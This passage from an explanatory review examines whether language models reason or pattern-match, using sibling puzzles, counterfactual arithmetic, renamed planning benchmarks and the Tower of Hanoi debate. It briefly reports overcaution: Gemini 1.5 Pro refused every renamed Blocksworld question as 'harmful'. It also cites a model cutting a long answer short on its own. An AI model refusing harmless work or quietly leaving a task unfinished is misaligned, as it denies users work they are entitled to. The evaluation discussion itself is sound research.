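Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't handle family relations or the addition. They kept the description of the family but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had almost completely failed the original question did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The answer to the last question is also M + 1, so the models could count Alice among the girls, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

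This design also has the opposite weakness, because a model can pass after training on the template. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the researchers published the original question, and it solved nearly every version, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did much worse on a closely related question about Alice *and* Bob, which was not yet public. To see whether training could produce this pattern, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples made from the original template. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original question, but it still did badly on the question about Alice and Bob. This doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trained on the puzzle, but it shows that a model that has learned a narrow template can appear to understand a problem until someone changes the wording.

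Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. The researchers tested them on less well-known variants of the puzzle, including AIW Friends, which replaces siblings with male and female friends. The table compares the models' accuracy on AIW Friends with their accuracy on two sets of much harder problems, the 2024 olympiad qualifier (AIME) and a collection of competition problems (MATH-500).

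| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIW Friends ranged from nearly 100% on one version to about 20% on another. The distilled model in the last row learned by imitating DeepSeek's reasoning traces. It scored lower than it would have by guessing small numbers, so it probably made the same mistake nearly every time. Two closed models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% over three such puzzles, and their accuracy varied only slightly, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had trained on similar questions.

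These results are good evidence that high scores on difficult mathematics don't guarantee reliability on easy problems. They are weaker evidence of how widespread the problem is, because the puzzles are few and closely related, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. The reasoning models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't assume that the frontier models of late 2026 show the same swings.

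### Changed rules and useless facts

A counterfactual test changes a convention that almost all training text follows. For example, 35 + 26 is 61 in ordinary arithmetic but 62 in base nine, where the digits stop at 8. A model that recites familiar sums will give the wrong answer, whereas one that has learned how carrying works only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues made this test well known with *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on eleven tasks with a changed rule. The tasks included arithmetic in unusual bases, a version of Python that counts list positions from one, and chess with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped. They also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the changed rule. The models usually did better than chance but much worse than under the normal rule, which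 suggests that they had some general skill but also relied heavily on patterns learned from the normal version.

Changing the rule of a familiar task, such as by asking for arithmetic in base nine, rules out recitation of the usual answer. It can't show whether a successful model applied the new rule or had already trained on examples of it, since base-nine arithmetic appears on the internet. Renamed planning problems, such as Mystery Blocksworld, use a similar idea.

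As of 2025, reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have removed the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained with existing methods still struggled in counterfactual scenarios despite strong benchmark scores.

Adding irrelevant information tests whether a model can tell which facts affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted plausible but irrelevant clauses into their arithmetic questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

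The useless clause lowered the scores of even the strongest models of 2024. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. Smaller models did far worse, and showing them eight worked examples of the same question without the clause didn't generally restore their scores. These drops are better evidence of pattern completion than the effect of new names and numbers is, because subtracting the small kiwis makes sense only as a habit learned from exercises in which every number matters. Długosz and colleagues left this part of the study out of their re-analysis, so their statistical objections don't settle it either way.

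Some of the added clauses could seem relevant, though. One question was how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why it was included. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items.

Schoolchildren make a similar mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. They had presumably learned that school problems have answers and that they should use the given numbers to find them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect something close to this of language models.

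### When a failure misleads

A failed test needs as much scrutiny as a passed one. Block distinguished a *disposition* to behave intelligently, which is what a system does in response to each input, from a *capacity* to do so, which is what it would do given that input and suitable internal conditions. A paralysed person, for example, may have the capacity to answer a question without any disposition to answer it. Tests measure what a model does under particular conditions, but researchers often draw conclusions about what it is able to do.

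Some unsuitable conditions are easy to recognise, such as a plan that exceeds the model's output limit or a problem that has no solution. The effect of prompt wording is less obvious. Długosz and colleagues reworded the prompt in four ways for the eight models whose accuracy had changed significantly. For five of the models, the change was no longer significant under any of the four wordings. Two of the wordings asked for a short program instead of a written calculation, so ordinary software did the arithmetic.

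The amount of reasoning may also affect scores. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of automatically generated abstract puzzles, reports results for several OpenAI models on 108 tasks. GPT-5 solved 38% and used an average of 3,175 tokens, while the newer GPT-5.4 solved 23% and used an average of 989. GPT-5.4 may have solved fewer tasks because it stopped sooner, rather than because it was less able. But length doesn't explain all the differences between models, since GPT-5.2 used about as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and solved 18%.

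Repeating a question can help separate occasional slips from systematic errors. If a model knows the method but sometimes miscounts, its wrong answers should be scattered and the right answer should be the most common. The earlier version of the Alice study found the opposite on the hard versions of its problem. When Alice had four sisters, even GPT-4o answered four most often, so a majority vote would have selected the wrong answer. GPT-4o made this systematic error even though it could solve the same problem with other numbers.

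A hint can reveal an ability that the plain question did not. Nezhurina and colleagues added the sentence "Alice is female" to the puzzle, which is redundant because the question already calls her "she". Average accuracy rose, and for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B it rose on every version. These models evidently had much of what they needed but failed to use it. But a tester can't keep adding hints and still credit the model with the result. If a prompt says to count Alice as her brother's sister, the person who wrote it has done most of the reasoning. Block describes a similar case, in which a man plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other.

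People also reason less well about unfamiliar material. In the best-known example, the Wason selection task, participants see four cards and must say which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that about three quarters of their participants chose correctly when the rule was about beer and the legal drinking age. None did when it was about letters and numbers, although the logic was the same. A drop in accuracy on an unfamiliar version therefore doesn't prove that a system can't reason, unless we would say the same of most people.

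The size of the drop may still distinguish models from people, but both must take the same test to find out. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave both the same test in 2024, using puzzles such as "if abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" with normal and scrambled alphabets. People still did well with the scrambled alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. All three predate reasoning models.

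## Freshly generated and renamed planning tasks

Researchers were renaming planning problems before reasoning models existed. The most used part of PlanBench, the benchmark from 2022, is a set of 600 Blocksworld instances with three to five blocks, which need plans of 2 to 16 steps. A second set presents the same problems under the Mystery names. Here is the unstacking action again, with the same variables as before:

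```
(:action feast
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (province ?top) (craves ?top ?under))
  :effect (and (not (harmony)) (not (province ?top))
               (not (craves ?top ?under))
               (province ?under) (pain ?top)))
```

"Harmony" stands for an empty hand, "province" for a clear block, "craves" for being on top of something and "pain" for being held.

Such names don't affect a classical planner, but language models before o1 almost always failed on problems that used them. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports scores for ten of these models. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no model reached 5% on the renamed Mystery set. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems and one of the renamed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of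 the Mystery questions, saying that a reply would be harmful. Names like "attack" and "pain" can mislead a model because it associates them with other subjects.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the older models could plan but couldn't decode the names. They included the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms in the prompt, so a model that could translate and then plan should have recovered most of its usual score. GPT-4's score rose only to 10%.

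OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to do much better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. In case the Mystery names had leaked into training data, the researchers also made a version with random strings for names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar fall in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane, from 94% with the usual names to 52% with random ones.

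A drop of 60 percentage points on problems with at most five blocks means that o1-preview depended heavily on familiar words. But it also solved 224 problems with random names, where earlier models had scored zero, and associations between words can't explain those solutions. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the random version also changed the format of the prompt, and o1-preview seemed to have a cap on its reasoning that may have cut some attempts short. At the time, the researchers, including Kambhampati, described earlier language models as approximate retrievers and wrote that o1 seemed to be "trained to be an approximate reasoner". Kambhampati now describes reasoning models less generously.

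### Competition problems with random names

PlanBench's 600 problems are small and have been public for years. Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, within the competition's size ranges. They then made a second version of every problem, replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

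Each model received the domain and the instance in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The researchers checked each plan with the validator VAL. For comparison, they ran three classical planners: LAMA, the baseline in earlier studies of language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

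| Solver | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more of the 360 problems than the best planner, and its lead was uneven. It was well ahead in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies (44 against 23), but well behind in Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary rovers (16 against 31). Running all three planners one after another would have solved at least 253 problems, more than any model did. The paper's word "rivals" is therefore fair, but "surpasses", which it also uses, is a little strong. Even so, a general-purpose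 text model matched specialised programs that researchers had refined for decades, on problems where its predecessors of two or three years earlier solved none. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for a lift carrying passengers between floors, had 1,729 steps.

The effect of renaming differs greatly between models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the problems it had solved with the original names, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. On PlanBench's far easier problems, o1-preview had lost 62%. If reasoning models succeeded mainly by matching familiar words to familiar plans, the strongest of them should have lost far more than 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote longer traces for the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the limit may explain a few of its failures.

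### Recognising a renamed domain

A defender of pattern completion can reply that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the old puzzles even though every name had been replaced with a random string. Corrêa and colleagues could tell because Google lets users see reasoning from the Gemini models. When a problem involved pushing objects around a grid, the model often wrote that it was Sokoban, the warehouse puzzle. It consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four.

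This lets us check the reply against the scores. If recognition explained the model's success, renaming should have lowered its scores only slightly in the domains it recognised and much more in the others.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Recognised* | | | |
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | paint floor tiles in a pattern | 25 | 18 |
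| Sokoban | push boxes onto marked squares | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | | **104** | **97** |
| *Not recognised* | | | |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | carry passengers by lift | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | collect samples and send data | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 |
| **Total** | | **141** | **134** |

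Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer problems in each group after renaming. Recognition can't explain its results in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner, where it still solved 134 of 180 renamed problems, but it may have helped in the other four domains.

The matching sevens make the comparison look more exact than it is. Each model tried each problem only once, so chance alone can change a score by several problems. After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at Transport and Gemini 2.5 Pro's Spanner score rose from 31 to 41, though the random strings are very unlikely to have helped. A model may also recognise a puzzle without naming it. Two of the unrecognised domains, Childsnack and Spanner, involve repeating a short routine many times, which may make them easy to plan in whatever names are used.

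The weaker models, by contrast, had larger drops in the four domains that Gemini recognised. There, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 50 solved problems to 12 and GPT-5 from 73 to 43. In the other four, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 107 to 81 and GPT-5 from 132 to 109. Familiar names therefore helped these models most in domains such as Blocksworld and Sokoban, as one would expect if they relied on remembered material about well-known puzzles. Another possible explanation is that mistakes matter more in those domains, since one badly placed box can make a Sokoban problem unsolvable. For DeepSeek-R1 at least, pattern completion remains a reasonable explanation for much of the drop.

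The new instances and renamed tasks keep the rules of the eight original domains, which were all public before any of these reasoning models existed, so the models may have trained on similar problems. The models also used far more computing resources than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the problems they solved, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

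### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more optimistic in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems with up to hundreds of towers and reported that the length of its plans followed the shortest possible length "with near-perfect precision".

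Their problems have a special form that makes the shortest length easy to calculate. In the main sets, the goal is to build one new tower from chosen blocks, each of which starts in a different tower. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of chosen blocks and $\mathrm{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks lying on top of block $b$, the shortest plan has

$$C = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{T}} 2\,\mathrm{depth}(b) + 2(|\mathcal{T}| - 1)$$

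actions. In one of their examples the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so the solver needs 20 actions to clear them and 2 more to make the final move. The model has to piece the towers together from a shuffled list of facts, which demands careful bookkeeping. But once it has done so, a fixed routine gives the shortest plan: dig out each chosen block and leave everything else alone. The restriction on the goals thus supplies the kind of simple recipe that optimal planning usually lacks.

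When the researchers relaxed the restriction and put two chosen blocks in each tower, Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for about 58% of the problems, but they were typically 25 to 35% too long. It found a shortest plan for only 10%. On the corresponding standard set it did so for 21%, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect precision. Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model has an efficient strategy for separate towers and uses a cruder one when the towers interact. That looks more like choosing from a few methods than searching for the best plan.

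The paper also reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved problems on which both LAMA and an optimal planner failed. The planners had 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes, so we can conclude little from this comparison.

A more useful part of the study disguises Blocksworld as a puzzle about a graph, in which the table becomes a root node, the hand becomes a "transfer node" and unstacking becomes detaching a leaf from its parent. Gemini 3 Pro still produced shortest plans for some very large problems, though it began to fail earlier than with the original version, at around 90 chosen blocks. This disguise goes further than random strings because it changes the description as well as the names. But it is also milder in one respect, because "leaf", "parent" and "detach" are everyday programming words that bring helpful associations of their own.

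### Telling what is impossible

A solver needs only one path to the goal to find a plan, but to establish that no plan exists, it has to rule out every path, either by checking all the reachable states or by finding a general argument that covers them. Having learned what plans usually look like does little to help a model show that none exists.

Early results on recognising unsolvable problems were poor. Valmeekam and colleagues added a contradictory demand to the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems, and o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible but wrote a full plan for 54. With random names it recognised only 16%, and it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four older non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, with a range of prompts and agent programs.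 The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts. They almost never gave up on a solvable one, so they seem to treat questions as answerable by default, much as the schoolchildren did with the captain's age.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer evidence that this weakness is separate from the rest of planning. They used ACPBench Hard, a benchmark that splits planning into eight kinds of question, with 130 of each. Some concern a single step, such as which facts will hold after a given action. Others concern all possible sequences of actions. One of these is to name an action that can never become possible, such as stacking A on itself in Blocksworld, where a block in the hand doesn't count as clear. Another is to name a landmark, a fact that every plan must make true at some point. In the three-block problem worked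 through earlier, "A is clear" is a landmark, since nothing can move A until C is off it.

Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability $\theta$ for each test-taker and a difficulty $b$ for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With a single ability, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

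If planning were one skill, a formula of this kind should describe the data well. The researchers compared it with formulas that use up to four abilities, and the best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities that multiply:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2).$$

Because the probabilities are multiplied, one ability can't make up for the other. A model with a 90% chance of meeting a question's first requirement and a 10% chance of meeting its second answers correctly 9% of the time.

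Answering questions about single steps depends mostly on the first ability, and answering questions about what can be reached depends on the second. The usual ways of improving a model affect the two very differently. Model size had an estimated effect of 4.34 on the first ability and 0.07 on the second. A chain of thought raised the first and, if anything, slightly lowered the second. With a chain of thought, the open model Qwen3.5 27B correctly answered 93% of the questions about checking a plan, but only 7% of those asking for an action that can never become possible.

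The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. On average the probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' own verdicts on the same answers were right 50% of the time. On questions about the state after an action, the probe reached 88%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the models' answers did not reflect. On questions about landmarks and impossible actions it reached only about 58%, which suggests that a better prompt would have less unused information to draw on. However, because a probe learns from labelled examples, it can detect information that the model cannot use, so the gap between 66% and 50% does not measure how much a different prompt could improve the models' accuracy.

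A further experiment showed more directly that Qwen3.5 27B had difficulty listing the relevant reachable states. Its accuracy on one type of question rose from 57% to 70% when it received a complete and correct list. When it had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program got the rules or the enumeration wrong. Whenever the program listed the states correctly, the final answer was right.

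These results all come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. The results are good evidence that planning ability isn't a single quantity, but they only weakly support the claim that scale will never improve the second ability.

### Domains that had never been published

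The most demanding tests use new rules as well as new problems. Two of the five domains that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used were new: one assigns traffic to servers with limited capacity, and the other moves hospital patients between wards and beds. The new domains were not consistently harder for the models than Blocksworld and other old ones, but this isn't good evidence against memorisation because the tasks weren't matched for difficulty. The shortest plans in the new domains have 2 to 11 steps, while those in Logistics have up to 63.

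In *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, Li and Kingsford (2026) invented a domain in which every action pours some amount of liquid from one vessel into another. A simple task might provide 10 litres each of three pure liquids and ask for 5 litres of a mixture in the proportions 40:40:20, which takes pours of 2, 2 and 1 litres. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95% of the problems in which ordinary linear equations give the amounts. It solved 33% when the liquids had to pass through an intermediate vessel whose contents depended on the plan. Its score on these harder problems rose to 87% when it was prompted to identify the gap between the current state and the goal, work out each missing quantity before acting, and record the contents of every vessel after every pour.

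Claude evidently had most of the skills the harder problems required but didn't organise them unprompted. The same instructions raised GPT-5.4's score only from 29% to 47%. Li and Kingsford switched off the models' built-in reasoning to keep it from interfering with the prompts, so these scores don't show how the models would perform with reasoning on. They might well have adopted something like this method on their own.

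*MindTopo* (2026) tests newer models on a different kind of puzzle, which requires reasoning and planning with topological properties such as enclosure, order and knots. GPT-6 Astra averaged 50% on the planning tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 20%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the best planners on competition problems, only 4%. On the easiest level, GPT-6 Astra scored 82% and people scored nearly 100%. These puzzles differ from PDDL problems in too many ways for us to say which difference mattered, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's competition score clearly doesn't measure a skill that carries over to every planning task.

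The strongest evidence on new rules comes from *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote search heuristics instead of plans. The researchers asked it for a heuristic for each of 13 domains, along with a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the number of actions remaining. With such a heuristic, the standard search algorithm A* is certain to return a shortest plan if it returns one. The researchers created three of the domains, which had not been published before the experiment.

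It is enough to prove two things about the estimate $h$: that $h = 0$ whenever the goal holds, and that no single action lowers it by more than one. A plan with $n$ actions can then bring the estimate down by at most $n$, and it must end at zero, so the estimate at the start can't have been greater than $n$. For the lift domain, GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristic was

$$h = 2W + R + F,$$

where $W$ is the number of passengers still waiting, $R$ the number riding, and $F$ the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. Suppose that the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger going to floor 5, while two people on floor 3 want to go to floors 5 and 6. Then $h = 4 + 1 + 3 = 8$. The shortest plan also has eight actions, since the lift must make three moves, two people must board and three must get out.

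GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a correct proof for each of the 13 domains. In the ten competition domains, the resulting planner solved 281 of 900 test problems, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. In the three unpublished domains, it solved 67 of 270 and Scorpion solved 51. Of the 595 competition problems that had more objects than any the model had worked with, the planner solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13. The heuristic for Spanner also detects dead ends by checking whether enough usable spanners remain within reach for the nuts that are still loose. The smaller models in Huang and colleagues' study had great difficulty with this kind of judgement.

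This is hard to explain as retrieval of old solutions, because no solutions were available for the unpublished domains and each proof covers problems of any size that meet its stated assumptions. It could be called pattern completion only in a much broader sense, such as reusing general techniques for designing heuristics and proving things about them, which human specialists also do.

But GPT-5.6 Sol had a lot of help. It worked for about 70 minutes per domain and tried about ten versions of each heuristic, while a proof checker rejected faulty proofs and trial runs showed which versions worked best. Both Kambhampati and the ARC Prize Foundation expect language models to do well under these conditions. A* also did all the searching, so GPT-5.6 Sol never had to keep track of a long sequence of moves. The researchers ran the process only once per domain, and nearly all of the planner's advantage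 in the unpublished domains came from one, about routing quantum bits, where it solved 22 problems and Scorpion solved 7. In the other two combined, the planner solved 45 and Scorpion solved 44.

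## Why accuracy falls on long puzzles

When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics, a search algorithm kept track of the moves. A model that writes out a plan itself has to get every move right, and in several well-known tests accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. This may be because the model learned only the solutions to small cases and not a general method. Or it may know the method but make mistakes while carrying it out, as a person might when adding up a thousand numbers by hand.

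### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure works for any number of disks: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the number of moves is

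$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap places along a line, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld in which the solver merges two stacks into one, alternating their blocks.

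The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but doesn't write long reasoning traces. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move.

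On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest. In its traces for easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the solution late, and beyond a certain size it never found one.

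The reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew. Surprisingly, the traces became shorter again near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were well below their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

For two of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution procedure in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this remarkable because devising a solution should take more work than following one. It is less remarkable for Checker Jumping, because the procedure was a trial-and-error search, which can take much longer to carry out step by step than the solution itself. For the Tower of Hanoi, the result suggests that the models didn't fail because they hadn't been told the method.

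The researchers concluded that the models' problem-solving abilities did not generalise beyond a certain complexity. Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, and interpreted the collapse in accuracy as a failure to reason reliably beyond the training distribution.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that Apple had mistaken limits on the length of answers for limits on reasoning. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, which is more than the models could write. A list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 and would fit, but most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledged. An earlier draft put the limit at six or seven disks because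 it assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step. Lawsen withdrew that assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do this.

Lawsen's remaining explanation was that models stop on purpose. In another user's replication, a model had written that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early surely accounts for some failures, but it produces an incomplete list of correct moves, whereas Apple's simulator usually found a wrong move. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 50 of 255.

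Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), a team at the Spanish National Research Council, tested whether output length explains the fall in accuracy. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a fixed number of moves at a time, then started the next request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also wrote fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard. Each request asked for the same number of moves as before, so the length of the required answer can't explain that drop.

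Even when the puzzle is split into stages, the model still has to get all 255 moves right, and one mistake in any stage spoils the trial. The experiment is therefore good evidence against output limits as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the method. Isolated mistakes are a weaker explanation for the results of a second version, in which two copies of the model took turns proposing moves and began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions and never finished, whereas a solver following the method would never return to an earlier position.

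Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing results was stronger. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet Apple had included larger groups and counted every one as a failure. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. Puzzles with a boat that size are easier than the number of pairs suggests, because one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, which is always safe and needs 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine exists and few sequences work. But impossible puzzles can't explain all of Apple's River Crossing results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

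Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This test shows that a model can state the procedure, but not that it can follow it, because the computer that runs the program makes all 32,767 moves. A pattern completer should also do well on the test, since the program appears in many textbooks.

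Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper before presenting it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later in 2025. They limited River Crossing to five pairs and the Tower of Hanoi to 12 disks, added another pair of open models, and answered their critics in an appendix. They changed the wording less. They still report a "complete accuracy collapse" in the abstract, though in the body they now write that accuracy falls to "near-zero" rather than zero. They ended the first abstract by raising questions about the models' "true reasoning capabilities", and in the new one they ask about the nature of those capabilities.

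### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, that its errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. The probability of solving a puzzle with $n$ disks is then

$$P_n = p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
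| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success: $P_{n+1} = p\,P_n^2$, where $p$ is the chance of getting a single move right. Squaring barely changes a probability close to one but quickly shrinks a smaller one towards zero. Accuracy plotted against the number of disks can therefore drop suddenly even when the model's error rate per move stays constant.

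Apple's figures for DeepSeek-R1 fit this formula surprisingly well. The model solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, the formula predicts success rates of 43% for seven disks, 3% for nine and 0.1% for ten. Shojaee and colleagues saw no successes in 25 attempts at nine disks, which would happen more than 40% of the time if each attempt had a 3% chance of success. The collapse can therefore be explained without assuming that the model lacks an algorithm.

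The same reasoning also weakens their argument that models are inconsistent because they sometimes go wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but get past move 100 with 10. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each move, about 40% of its attempts will fail by move 50 and 37% will get past move 100, whatever the number of disks. The point of failure would therefore vary widely between attempts even if the model applied the same method every time.

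Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out bad luck in another way, by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero so that it always chose the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed, slightly earlier than with normal sampling, so random token choice is not the main source of the errors. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and because there is only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size, a model that always writes the same answer effectively gets one attempt at each size.

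Compounding errors don't explain why traces become shorter as puzzles grow. They also don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule by the fourth move of River Crossing, although it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. No single error rate fits both results. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had little to remember because River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the web. The better explanation for this puzzle is still that the model lacks a method for solving it.

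A model that makes 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi may not know the general procedure. The first 63 moves of the solution are the solution for six disks, and the first 127 are the solution for seven, with two pegs swapped where necessary. A model that had memorised the solutions to these smaller puzzles would also start correctly and then go wrong.

### When the model already has the plan

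One way to separate the two explanations is to test models on a task that requires no planning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The models then looked up each word in a series and kept a running total of the numbers. They had nothing to work out beyond the next addition, so any failure must have been in execution.

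If the error rate is constant, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

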